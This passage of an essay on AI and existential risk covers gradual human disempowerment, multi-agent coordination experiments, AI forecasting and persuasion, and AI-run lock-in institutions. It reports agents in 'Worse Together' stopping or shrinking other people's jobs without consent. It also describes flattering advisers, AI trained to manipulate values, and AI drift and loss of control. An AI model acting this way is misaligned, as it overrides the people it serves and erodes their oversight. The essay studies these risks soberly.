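Nobody has measured $g$, but an initial loss of 10% would become 20% if $g$ is 0.5 and 50% if $g$ is 0.8. If $g$ is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Davidson asked why the three systems, which start out serving people, wouldn't keep one another that way. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the feedback could easily go the other way. If people who lose ground in one system fight harder in the others, $g$ is negative, and at −0.5 the 10% loss shrinks to under 7%.

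### When every AI obeys

Suppose two groups of companies start out the same size. In one group, AI makes every decision and the companies grow by 30% a year. In the other, people approve the big decisions, and the delay reduces growth to 25%. The second group has 40% of the combined business after ten years, 12% after fifty and 2% after a hundred. By then people make hardly any of the decisions, even though every AI system has done what its owner asked.

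Whether anyone has lost control depends on what the owners can still do. Davidson argues that an owner could let AI make as much money as possible, unsupervised, and then spend the profits. Kulveit doubts that the owner would keep control of the profits, and compares the owner to the British monarch. Officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say in how officials did this and could spend the money. The tax office still bears the King's name, but he can't direct it.

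Another participant objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way peacefully partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. On this reading, the history of monarchy still shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it is weak evidence that people can lose power without noticing.

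Kulveit also asks whose instructions a government's AI would follow. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. Davidson replied that officials should see this coming and change the AI's goals. If the AI instead served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship.

A much smaller experiment shows how obedient agents can produce a bad result for their users as a group. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated groups of people who had to share something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar or an overnight computing budget. Either one AI agent served everyone, or each person had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also finding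 a new slot for any patient they displaced. The other figures are percentages of the best possible result.

| What people shared | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Time to test software before a release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Fully booked clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

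With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four people to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without their consent four to seven times per run.

Paliskara and colleagues measured wasted resources, which are much less serious than a permanent loss of power, and simple remedies worked. When they told the clinic agents to insist on same-day bookings, act on information from relatives and finish each booking before ending the call, Opus 5's success rate rose to 95%, well above the single agent's. In the computing budget task, groups of four and eight agents beat the single agent when a lead agent was told to get the most value from the budget. Most of the remedies gave the agents a leader or common rules. A clinic can easily impose those, but rival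 companies need a regulator to do it, and rival states need a treaty or a common authority.

### Wearing society down

AI could also cause a catastrophe through many smaller harms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive route to catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one. On the accumulative route, lesser disruptions gradually weaken the systems people rely on, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include manipulation by AI assistants, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, falling trust and economic upheaval.

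Suppose, in a simple model with made-up numbers, that an undamaged society can absorb a shock of size 100, and the chance per century of a shock larger than $s$ is $1/s$. Each year, disruptions add $d$ points of damage and people repair a fraction $\rho$ of the existing damage, so the total levels off at $d/\rho$.

| New damage per year | Share of damage repaired per year | Total damage in the long run | Largest shock society can absorb | Chance of collapse per century |
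|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 10% | 40 | 60 | 1.7% |
| 8 | 10% | 80 | 20 | 5% |
| 8 | 7% | Over 100 | None | Certain within about 29 years |

In the third row, a shock that society would once have absorbed easily can destroy it, and no single disruption is the cause. In the last row, slower repair can cause a collapse without any shock.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas in the past people have organised, protested and changed how they used new technology. In the model, people who noticed the damage would repair it faster. If they doubled the repair rate in the last row to 14%, the damage would level off at 57 and the chance of collapse would be about 2.3% per century.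 But Jedlička also expects resistance to be disruptive. The expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrived, so the opposition that protects people from a slow decline might make war or revolution more likely.

### A danger with no end date

Disempowerment may never have a decisive moment, unlike a takeover attempt, which succeeds or fails at some point. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three ways, from a 2024 paper by Bales, that people could lose power to AI. AI systems might dominate them, undermine their ability to get what they want, or simply play the main role in deciding humanity's future. Only domination requires AI to use power against people.

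The pressure to hand over more decisions to AI lasts as long as AI decides faster or better than people, which may be forever. This makes disempowerment a state risk. If society had a 0.1% chance each year of passing a point of no return, the risk would be 9.5% per century, about as much as everything on Ord's list combined, apart from unaligned AI.

Kasirzadeh notes that Ord, in *The Precipice*, treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, so a slow decline might not have counted as one. Ord now includes a gradual shift of power among the main dangers from AI. It seems better to judge a catastrophe by its result, since people who permanently lose most of their prospects are no better off if the loss is slow.

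### Owners and voters

Davidson argues that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI earns wages, competition from new copies should push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, leaving AI with nothing to save. Governments could tax any surplus that remained. Some people would become extremely rich and others would have very little, but humans as a whole would still own the economy.

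Kulveit and his co-authors reply that this relies heavily on the state, because property is only as safe as the government that enforces it. A worker who loses their savings can still earn wages, but someone who lives entirely on investments has no other income. Ownership can also be hard to get. One co-author pointed out in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, under a structure that gives those shareholders almost no control.

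Davidson suggests that governments could tax AI to give everybody a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. People's income would no longer depend on yearly decisions by politicians. If this worked, it would turn part of the state risk into a step that society had to take only once. But if people spent all the interest, their investments would not grow. If those investments began as 30% of the world's capital, and the total grew by 10% a year, they would make up less than 3% after 25 years. People would be as rich as before, but they would have about a tenth of their original share of the economy, and probably of the influence that came with it. To keep their share, they would have to reinvest enough of the interest to match the growth of the whole economy.

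Losing control might matter less if protecting people took few resources. Giving everybody alive today ten times the average person's present energy use would take about 0.1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Davidson thinks that even a modest saver today could afford to live indefinitely in such a world, though family sizes would eventually need limits. A population that doubled every 25 years would grow about a trillionfold in a thousand years. Kulveit and his colleagues fear that human flourishing needs substantial resources in global terms, and that people without power might not get them. One co-author adds that an oligarch or government might find a use for those resources that seemed nobler than supporting humans as they are.

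Extinction is less likely because AI would need few resources to keep people alive, but Davidson describes a world in which AI gives its owners a tiny part of the value it creates and diverts more than 99% to worthless ends. People could live comfortably in that world while wasting nearly all of humanity's potential.

### Would good advice be enough?

Davidson's main objection is that the few dozen people who control the leading countries and AI companies could act together to keep their power. If researchers have solved alignment, these people can ask a truthful, superintelligent adviser what will happen, and it will warn them that they are about to lose control. They deal with one another repeatedly, so they should be able to agree to stop. Everyone else might still lose their influence, but the result would be an extreme concentration of power, reached without a coup.

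Advice might not save them, for several reasons. Leaders already choose bad advisers. AI companies may also find that customers prefer flattery to warnings, and leaders may knowingly accept a bad bargain. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines a leader who settles for a hundred years of wealth and power, after which AI can do as it pleases. If many leaders took that deal, those who refused would fall behind. *Worse Together* gives a small example of AI agents failing to act on what they know. In the hardest clinic scenarios, information about each patient arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases in which an urgent patient missed the deadline, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all the facts.

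Advice can also become a form of control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI that only gives advice and gains influence as its users stop second-guessing it. But following good advice may be sensible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, says that deferring to AI isn't harmful in itself, and that what matters is whether people still see reality accurately and act on their own values. Davidson thinks refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could even be a grave mistake, because humans are often selfish and incompetent.

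Davidson also tried to build the strongest case that humans could be disempowered even with alignment solved, and found it more convincing than expected. Competition could reward companies for selling AI that plays down long-term dangers, until even their own staff had no truthful AI to consult. Many people might believe that AI deserved to inherit the world, and treat warnings as attacks on their beliefs. Davidson still guessed that all humans losing power despite solved alignment was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, so if those had a 10% chance, it would have a 1% chance. A one-time risk of 1% would be much smaller than the risk from engineered pandemics, but a 1% risk every century would be a hundred times too high for existential security.

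### Could people take control back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Depending on AI doesn't by itself meet that definition, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or replace whoever decides. Davidson thinks the slow pace of such a loss would help protect people, because they could watch the problem develop and respond with better tools than they have today.

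People's chance of regaining control depends on whether they keep the means to do so. Suppose they have a 20% chance of regaining it in the first decade after losing it. If the chance stays at 20% in every decade, they have about an 89% chance of regaining control within a century. If it halves each decade, as people forget how to run things without AI and AI takes over more of the police and army, their chance of ever regaining control is only about 35%.

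In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter argues that corrigible AI, meaning AI that helps people notice and correct its mistakes, would solve the problem of people gradually losing control. It would at least keep correction technically possible, but someone would still have to ask for it, and the companies and governments running the AI might benefit from leaving things as they are. People would therefore need to insist, while they still had the influence to do so, that courts, elections and regulators keep enough power over AI to force changes.

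## Could AI make humanity wise enough to keep risk low?

Insisting on this in time would take foresight and restraint, and many people who expect the time of perils to end hope that humanity will acquire more of both. Sagan thought people had become powerful "without becoming commensurately wise", and would destroy themselves if their power kept growing but their wisdom did not. In *The Precipice*, Ord treats humanity as a single young agent that could become more patient, prudent and united as it grows up, even if individual people changed very little. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks.

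Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* that this argument lacks detail. Neither Sagan nor Ord explains why we should expect a dramatic gain in wisdom, or how it would cause a quick and enormous fall in risk. The trends Bostrom mentions are plausible but moderate, and he attributes the hope to "an optimist" without claiming that greater sanity would be enough.

Thorstad then looks at two of Ord's virtues, unity and patience. If a country with 5% of the world's people cares only about its own citizens, it ignores 95% of the harm from an existential catastrophe. A united humanity would count all of it, but that would make reducing the risk only twenty times as important as it is to that country. Humanity could become more patient by giving future generations a say, for example through commissioners who speak for them, but Thorstad expects voters to reject any government much more patient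 than they are.

The limit of twenty doesn't apply to dangers that countries create through rivalry. Suppose two equal countries can each build a weapon that transfers 10 points from the other country to its owner but creates a risk that makes each country lose 4 points. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, but if both build, each ends up 8 points worse off. A united government would build neither weapon, since the transfers cancel out and only the risk remains. Uniting the countries only doubles the weight they give to the risk, yet it removes the risk completely. But wisdom alone isn't enough to unite them, because that takes a treaty both can trust or a common authority.

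Impatience may also matter less than Thorstad suggests, because people alive today have a lot to lose. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. The table applies that figure to existential risk, treating a catastrophe as the death of everyone alive.

| Existential risk per century | Risk per year | Yearly value of removing it, per American | Yearly value for the whole United States |
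|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.18% | $18,000 | About $6 trillion |
| 1% | 0.01% | $1,000 | $340 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | $100 | $34 billion |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | $10 | $3.4 billion |

A government that cared only about its living citizens would have good reason to spend huge sums to reduce the risk Ord estimates, and a fair amount even if the risk were only 0.1% per century. No government spends anything like this, so impatience can't be the main obstacle. Politicians may not believe the estimates, know what to spend the money on, or want to pay if they hope other countries will. Impatience would matter most once the risk was already small, when the living would gain little from reducing it further.

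AI might help with disbelief and confusion. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, proposes speeding up the development of AI tools that forecast dangers, check facts, help with philosophical questions, and negotiate and verify agreements. Companies will build many of these tools eventually, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think extra effort could bring some forward by months or even years, which might be enough for a protective tool to arrive before the danger it addresses. They would like about 30% of the people working on existential risk to focus on this. This is the kind of mechanism Thorstad found missing, and researchers have now tested parts of it.

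### Seeing dangers coming

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. ForecastBench is an ongoing contest that compares them with AI systems on two kinds of question. Dataset questions cover topics like stock prices and interest rates, while market questions come from prediction platforms and often need judgement about one-off events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches the news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

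Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and come from individuals working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they update their forecasts. It also questions how much the AI systems add to the market prices they see. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench reliably beat the price, and 442 did worse. The superforecasters' median didn't reliably beat it either. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market on a harder test.

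The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running live contests between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, so where the professionals gave the true outcome 60%, the bots typically gave it about 49%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the bots averaged −0.26 that summer, equivalent to 59.8% against 60%. That gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In a separate Metaculus tournament, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026). De Neufville,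 who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

AI can now forecast near-term events about as well as the best humans, at a tiny fraction of the price. The blogger Alexander points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A government could ask an AI forecaster thousands of questions a day and investigate any answers that looked alarming.

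The questions that matter most for existential risk are harder. A government choosing a policy needs conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if it acts and if it doesn't. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there think AI has improved since but is still behind the best superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. If crises lead to both treaties and wars, treaties will tend to precede wars without causing them. To measure how well AI separates causation from correlation, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

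Forecasts about AI itself have been poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts did. As an example, Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. People who extended technical trends did better, but that method may not work for politics and culture. According to Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, the technical predictions in an older forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo thinks politics and culture will increasingly decide how AI turns out.

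Existential security also depends on very small probabilities, which forecasting contests can barely test. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 possible disasters a 0.1% chance and none of them happens. That is good evidence that the average chance is below 1%, because at 1% at least one disaster would be 95% likely, but it is hardly any evidence that the chance is as low as 0.1%. Showing that the average is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 questions, and none of them could be about the end of humanity, because nobody would be left to score the forecast if it happened.

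If everyone relied on similar AI forecasters, the forecasts might also get worse. A market price is informative because traders look for facts that others have missed. If AI systems mostly repeat the price, and traders come to rely on those systems, fewer people will look for such facts. The systems' forecasts could then agree closely and all be wrong.

### Correcting false beliefs

A warning does little good if the public thinks it's a hoax. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people each named a conspiracy theory or other unfounded belief they held, and an AI model argued against it with facts and evidence. The conversations significantly lowered their confidence in these beliefs. Presenting the model as a human expert rather than an AI tool made no significant difference. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Chatbots reduce health-related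 conspiracy beliefs*, that chatbots weakened belief in health conspiracies even though people recognised them as AI.

Corrections can spread beyond the person who receives them. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites an experiment by Sun and Pan in which 754 people saw a fact-check or a simple rebuttal. Fact-checks made people more willing to share the correction, whether a human or an AI had done the checking. The experiment measured only what people intended to do, not whether they shared it.

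Gains like these could matter in a pandemic, because protection depends less on air filters when more people follow health advice. But the participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss their beliefs with a stranger, and the people who most need correcting may never start such a conversation.

People may also distrust the AI that corrects them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT had three rounds of conversation to move people from a misconception about economics to the view most economists hold. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A politician who dislikes what AI fact-checkers find could therefore make them less persuasive by calling them biased, even if they aren't.

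### Helping groups agree

Groups often decide badly even when their members together know enough to decide well. The 9/11 Commission found that different American agencies had held clues to the plot, but none had put them together. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, studied this problem on a small scale by asking 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person's share of the information pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew.

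Some of the groups had an AI facilitator that didn't know the right answer. It summarised the discussion, prompted a quiet member to speak or argued against an early consensus when it judged that this would help. All three members chose the best candidate in 33% of the groups without a facilitator and 57% of the groups with one. The figure for groups with a facilitator was the same whether the AI wrote to each member privately or to the whole group.

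Part of the gain may come from easier agreement, since facilitated groups were also more likely to vote unanimously and only unanimous groups could count as correct. But groups with a shared facilitator also showed signs of better thinking, bringing out an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. More than four in ten facilitated groups still failed.

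People may not notice the benefit of AI facilitation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups deciding how to divide money among charities rated their own effectiveness at 4.4 with an AI facilitator and 4.5 without one.

Political disagreements are harder because people differ over values as well as facts. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the top statements. The members vote on these and write criticisms, and the system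 produces a revised statement. This takes about 15 minutes per question.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that groups disagreed less after using the system, whereas discussions without a mediator didn't reduce disagreement. The results held in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. The preference for the AI was narrow, but it wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes.

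Speed may be the most useful feature of AI mediation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how American doctors, patients and officials rewrote the rules for allocating donated kidneys after extensive public consultation. Doctors and patients praised the new rules, but the process took 20 years, which would be far too slow if AI speeds up invention tenfold. The AI mediator could in principle combine the opinions of very large groups, though the experiments used small ones. It also tended to give minority views too much weight after people had criticised its first draft, so somebody would have to keep checking whether it was fair.

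*Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the limit, since people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that an AI representative deliberate for each person. That would save time, but it would hand one more decision to AI, which brings the dangers of gradual disempowerment.

Agreement can also be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a criticism by Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. A group can quickly agree that a laboratory is safe when everyone in it is wrong. A society that wants to avoid catastrophe needs some people to keep disagreeing, and tools that reward agreement might leave fewer people willing to do so.

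### Negotiation and advice

Rival governments have to bargain as well as deliberate. Forethought suggests that AI negotiators could explore many more possible deals than diplomats can, and take each side's secrets into account without revealing them to the other.

Confidentiality has limited value because each side can still lie to the mediator. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that even a trusted mediator will miss some deals. Suppose a buyer's highest acceptable price and a seller's lowest are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A deal is possible half the time, but both sides can gain by misstating their limits. A mediator who can't check their claims can at best arrange a deal when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25, which happens only 28% of the time.

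The deals lost to exaggeration are the least valuable ones and account for only about a sixth of the total gains. Rivals gain enormously from avoiding a catastrophe, so exaggeration probably isn't the main thing that stops them from making a deal. An AI could also do better than Myerson and Satterthwaite's mediator if both sides let it inspect their records and report only whether their claims were true. But no mediator can make the parties keep a promise, and reliable enforcement is much further off.

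A leader with a good AI adviser might avoid mistakes even without an agreement. Forethought thinks such advisers could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people understand fast-moving events. But Alexander notes that it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously. Politicians may also prefer an adviser that agrees with them, and developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, which can reward flattery.

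Suppose a minister is 70% sure that a plan is safe. An honest adviser approves 90% of safe plans and 20% of unsafe ones, so its approval should raise the minister's confidence to 91%. A flattering adviser approves 90% of safe plans and 80% of unsafe ones, so its approval should raise that confidence only to 72%. A minister who mistakes the flatterer for an honest adviser will be 91% sure of each plan it approves, even though more than a quarter of those plans are unsafe, and might have been more careful with no adviser.

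### Is it easier to persuade than to judge well?

Wei Dai, who criticised Christiano's claim that aligned AI could copy a rogue AI's strategies, fears that AI will corrupt people's values by default, even if developers solve alignment. A developer can train an AI to persuade simply by asking people what they believe before and after a conversation and rewarding the AI for the change. But defending people requires an AI that can tell good arguments about values from bad ones. Dai thinks that building one would require understanding what makes philosophical reasoning correct, which nobody yet does.

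AI can also change people without arguing. Dai points out that falling in love can transform what a person cares about. Developers could easily train AI to make people fall in love with it, but it's unclear how they would train AI to protect people from this, or whether most people would want the protection.

AI is likely to become good at persuasion first, then forecasting, and sound judgement about values last, if at all, because these skills differ in how quickly and clearly the results of training arrive. A persuader learns within minutes whether it has succeeded, and a forecaster within weeks or months. Someone who has adopted new values can't look up whether they are better than the old ones. The evidence so far roughly fits this order. AI can already shift firmly held beliefs and has caught up with the best forecasters, but models did only slightly better than chance when they had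 to choose between proposals for safety research.

Dai doubts that policymakers would care enough to regulate the corruption, even if aligned AI advisers foresaw it and urged them to act. Training an AI to manipulate people also seems easier to Dai than training one to predict the harm honestly and convince officials. And AI may not understand long chains of cause and effect well enough to write good regulations.

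Dai's argument leaves out that honest AI can use the same training. Whether people end up better informed depends partly on whether the truth is easier to argue for. The experiments on conspiracy theories don't settle this, because the AI was always arguing against unfounded beliefs. Suppose honest AI persuades twice as large a share of the people it talks to as misleading AI does. Two-thirds of people will end up with the true belief if both hold the same number of conversations, but only one in six will if misleading AI holds ten times as many. Who pays for the conversations could therefore matter more than whether the truth is easier to argue for.

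Dai's worry therefore seems manageable for factual questions, because honest AI can cite evidence and governments or charities could pay for more of it. The worry is much stronger for values, where nobody can score answers as right or wrong. A civilisation that lost most of what it cared about through manipulation might never notice, and that loss could itself be an existential catastrophe.

### From better decisions to lower risk

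Even if AI makes people wiser on balance, that wisdom lowers risk only through their actions. To stop a danger, they have to see it coming, believe the warning, act on it and choose something that works. The table is based on the assumptions that each of these four steps is equally likely to succeed and that any failure leads to disaster.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all four succeed | Cut in risk |
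|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 1.3-fold |
| 90% | 66% | About threefold |
| 99% | 96% | About 25-fold |
| 99.975% | 99.9% | A thousandfold |

AI has made the most progress on forecasting, which helps mainly with the first step. If forecasts became perfect while the other three steps stayed at 90%, the reduction in risk would grow only from 2.9-fold to 3.7-fold.

People may get more than one chance to stop a danger. With seven independent chances, each 66% likely to succeed, a danger would get past all seven only about once in 1,900 times. But the chances aren't independent, since an official who ignored the first warning will often receive the next one too.

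Greater unity would help too, but probably not by enough. If AI made humanity so united that risk fell by Thorstad's full factor of twenty, and better decisions cut it by another factor of three, the 8.7% risk per century that Ord's figures imply without unaligned AI would fall to about 0.15%. At that rate, humanity would still have only about one chance in two million of surviving another million years. Unity could do much more if most of the risk came from rivalry.

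Good habits can also lapse. Suppose wise behavior removed all of the 8.7% risk, and all of it returned whenever people lapsed. To keep the average at 0.01% per century, the lapses could total only about six weeks in every hundred years, a consistency no government or public has ever achieved.

Success in lowering risk makes lapses more likely, because people will then see expensive precautions against disasters that never happen. To know whether the precautions are still worth the money, they need to know how high the risk would be without them. AI forecasters still do worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones, and nobody can check the answer without removing the precautions.

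People could make the gains last longer by using a wise period to build protection that doesn't depend on continued wisdom. If AI persuaded governments to install air filters everywhere, for example, people would stay protected despite later inattention and bad decisions, at least until the filters needed replacing. Wisdom would then matter mostly as a way to get physical defences and treaties in place sooner, and how far risk fell would depend on how well those worked.

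The most durable protection is also the hardest to correct. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that tools for making binding commitments could lock in choices before people are wise enough to choose well, or help a small group keep power. A later generation could switch off a filter it no longer wanted, but it might have no way to repeal a treaty that AI enforced forever.

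## Could an AI-run institution keep its purpose for millions of years?

Existential security has to last far longer than any human institution has survived. The Catholic Church, one of the oldest, has existed for about 2,000 years and has changed a great deal. Treaties, police or safety laws would have to last 500 times as long to protect humanity for a million years.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to keep its purpose for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They think people could store the institution's goal without losing any detail and keep an AI staff faithful to it. If the institution also had uncontested military and economic power, it could prevent disruption for that long. Setting it up would be a lock-in, an event after which an important feature of the long-term future is far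 less open than before. They don't claim that anyone will do this.

They point out that AI could remove the main causes of past upheavals.

| What has changed or ended regimes | Example | Why it might not happen again |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Death of leaders | The Soviet Union changed after Stalin | AI systems don't age, and people can copy them |
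| New technology | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | A dominant institution could overpower any group that gained from an invention |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | Faithful AI soldiers would do neither |

Death may matter less than the table suggests. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

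### Storing the goal

Writing preserves people's words but not their judgement. We can read the Bible, but we can't ask the people who wrote it about genetic engineering. An AI could spend years discussing a goal with an institution's founders, including how to apply it in awkward cases, and then answer questions that the founders never considered. If scientists learn to emulate brains on computers, the founders could also store copies of themselves.

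Computers store data as bits, each either 0 or 1. If a computer keeps several copies of each bit, it can regularly compare them and reset any that differ from the majority. The table shows what would happen to a petabyte of data, or 8,000 trillion bits, if faults flipped about 15 in every trillion bits each day and the computer corrected them daily.

| Copies of each bit | Wrong bits after a million years | Wrong bits after a billion years |
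|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 44 trillion | About half of them |
| 3 | About 2,000 | About 2 million |
| 5 | Almost certainly none | Almost certainly none |

With five copies, the chance of even one wrong bit after a billion years is about 1 in 10,000. More sophisticated error-correcting codes need less extra storage. The same approach works for calculations, if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. The hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so protecting a trillion steps takes about twice as much hardware per step as protecting a million.

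This method fails if something damages all the copies at once, as an earthquake could if they were in one building, so the institution could store its data at several distant sites. If each of five sites had an independent 0.1% chance of losing its data each day, and staff restored it within a day, the chance of losing all five at once in a million years would be about 1 in 3 million. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack would be likely to erase the goal. Finnveden and his co-authors consider this part of their argument solid, and it is hard to fault as long as somebody keeps replacing worn-out machines.

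### Keeping the staff faithful

They are less certain that AI systems would keep pursuing the stored goal. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out sources of change they haven't identified.

The institution's AI systems would have to start out aligned. A dominant institution could align them more easily than today's companies can, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough and no rivals would be rushing it. It could use very slow and expensive methods to understand each system. It could also stop building new generations of AI, which would avoid the risk of misaligning each one.

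Aligned systems might still change as they gain experience, so the institution could regularly reset them to a version it has thoroughly tested. Suppose each system has a 1% chance per year of drifting away from its goal. After a century without resets, about 63% of systems would have drifted. With monthly resets, about 0.04% would have drifted at any given time, and none would stay that way for more than a month.

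Resets don't suit every job, because an engineer who forgot everything each month couldn't finish a large project. The institution could let some systems learn for longer and have less experienced ones supervise them. The supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could block obviously dangerous ones. As in MacAskill's plan for treaties, fresh copies of the original AI could settle difficult questions about the institution's goal. Everyone else would only need to follow their rulings and ask when unsure. This would keep departments from developing rival interpretations, but would make the institution depend heavily on a few judges.

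### When every copy makes the same mistake

The institution could reduce the judges' errors by asking several copies and following the majority. Suppose each copy is wrong 1% of the time, and the copies err independently. A majority of five is wrong only if at least three of them err, and the chance of that is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.01)^3(0.99)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.01)^4(0.99)+(0.01)^5\approx 0.00001$$

This is about once in 100,000 votes. With nine copies, it would be about once in 82 million.

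Adding more copies soon stops helping if they also share a flaw, such as a mistaken belief from their training, that makes them all wrong in 0.1% of cases.

| Copies voting | Wrong majorities if errors are independent | Wrong majorities with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 0.1% |

If the institution faced one decision per century in which a wrong answer would cause an existential catastrophe, five independent copies would keep the risk at 0.001% per century, well within the 0.01% limit for existential security. With the shared flaw, the risk would be 0.1%, ten times the limit.

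Voting works very well against random errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that finished a million-step task without a mistake by voting at every step. The winning margin needed at each step grew only with the logarithm of the task's length. But the method relies on independent samples, and copies of a model often make the same mistakes.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI in a mathematics competition, gives a formula for how much this matters. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of $N$ voters, the number of effectively independent votes is

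$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between errors is 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and even a million are equivalent to only about 3.3. In the study, telling each copy to use a different strategy didn't make the errors less alike. Finnveden and his co-authors propose a similar method, which is to give each judge a slightly different background.

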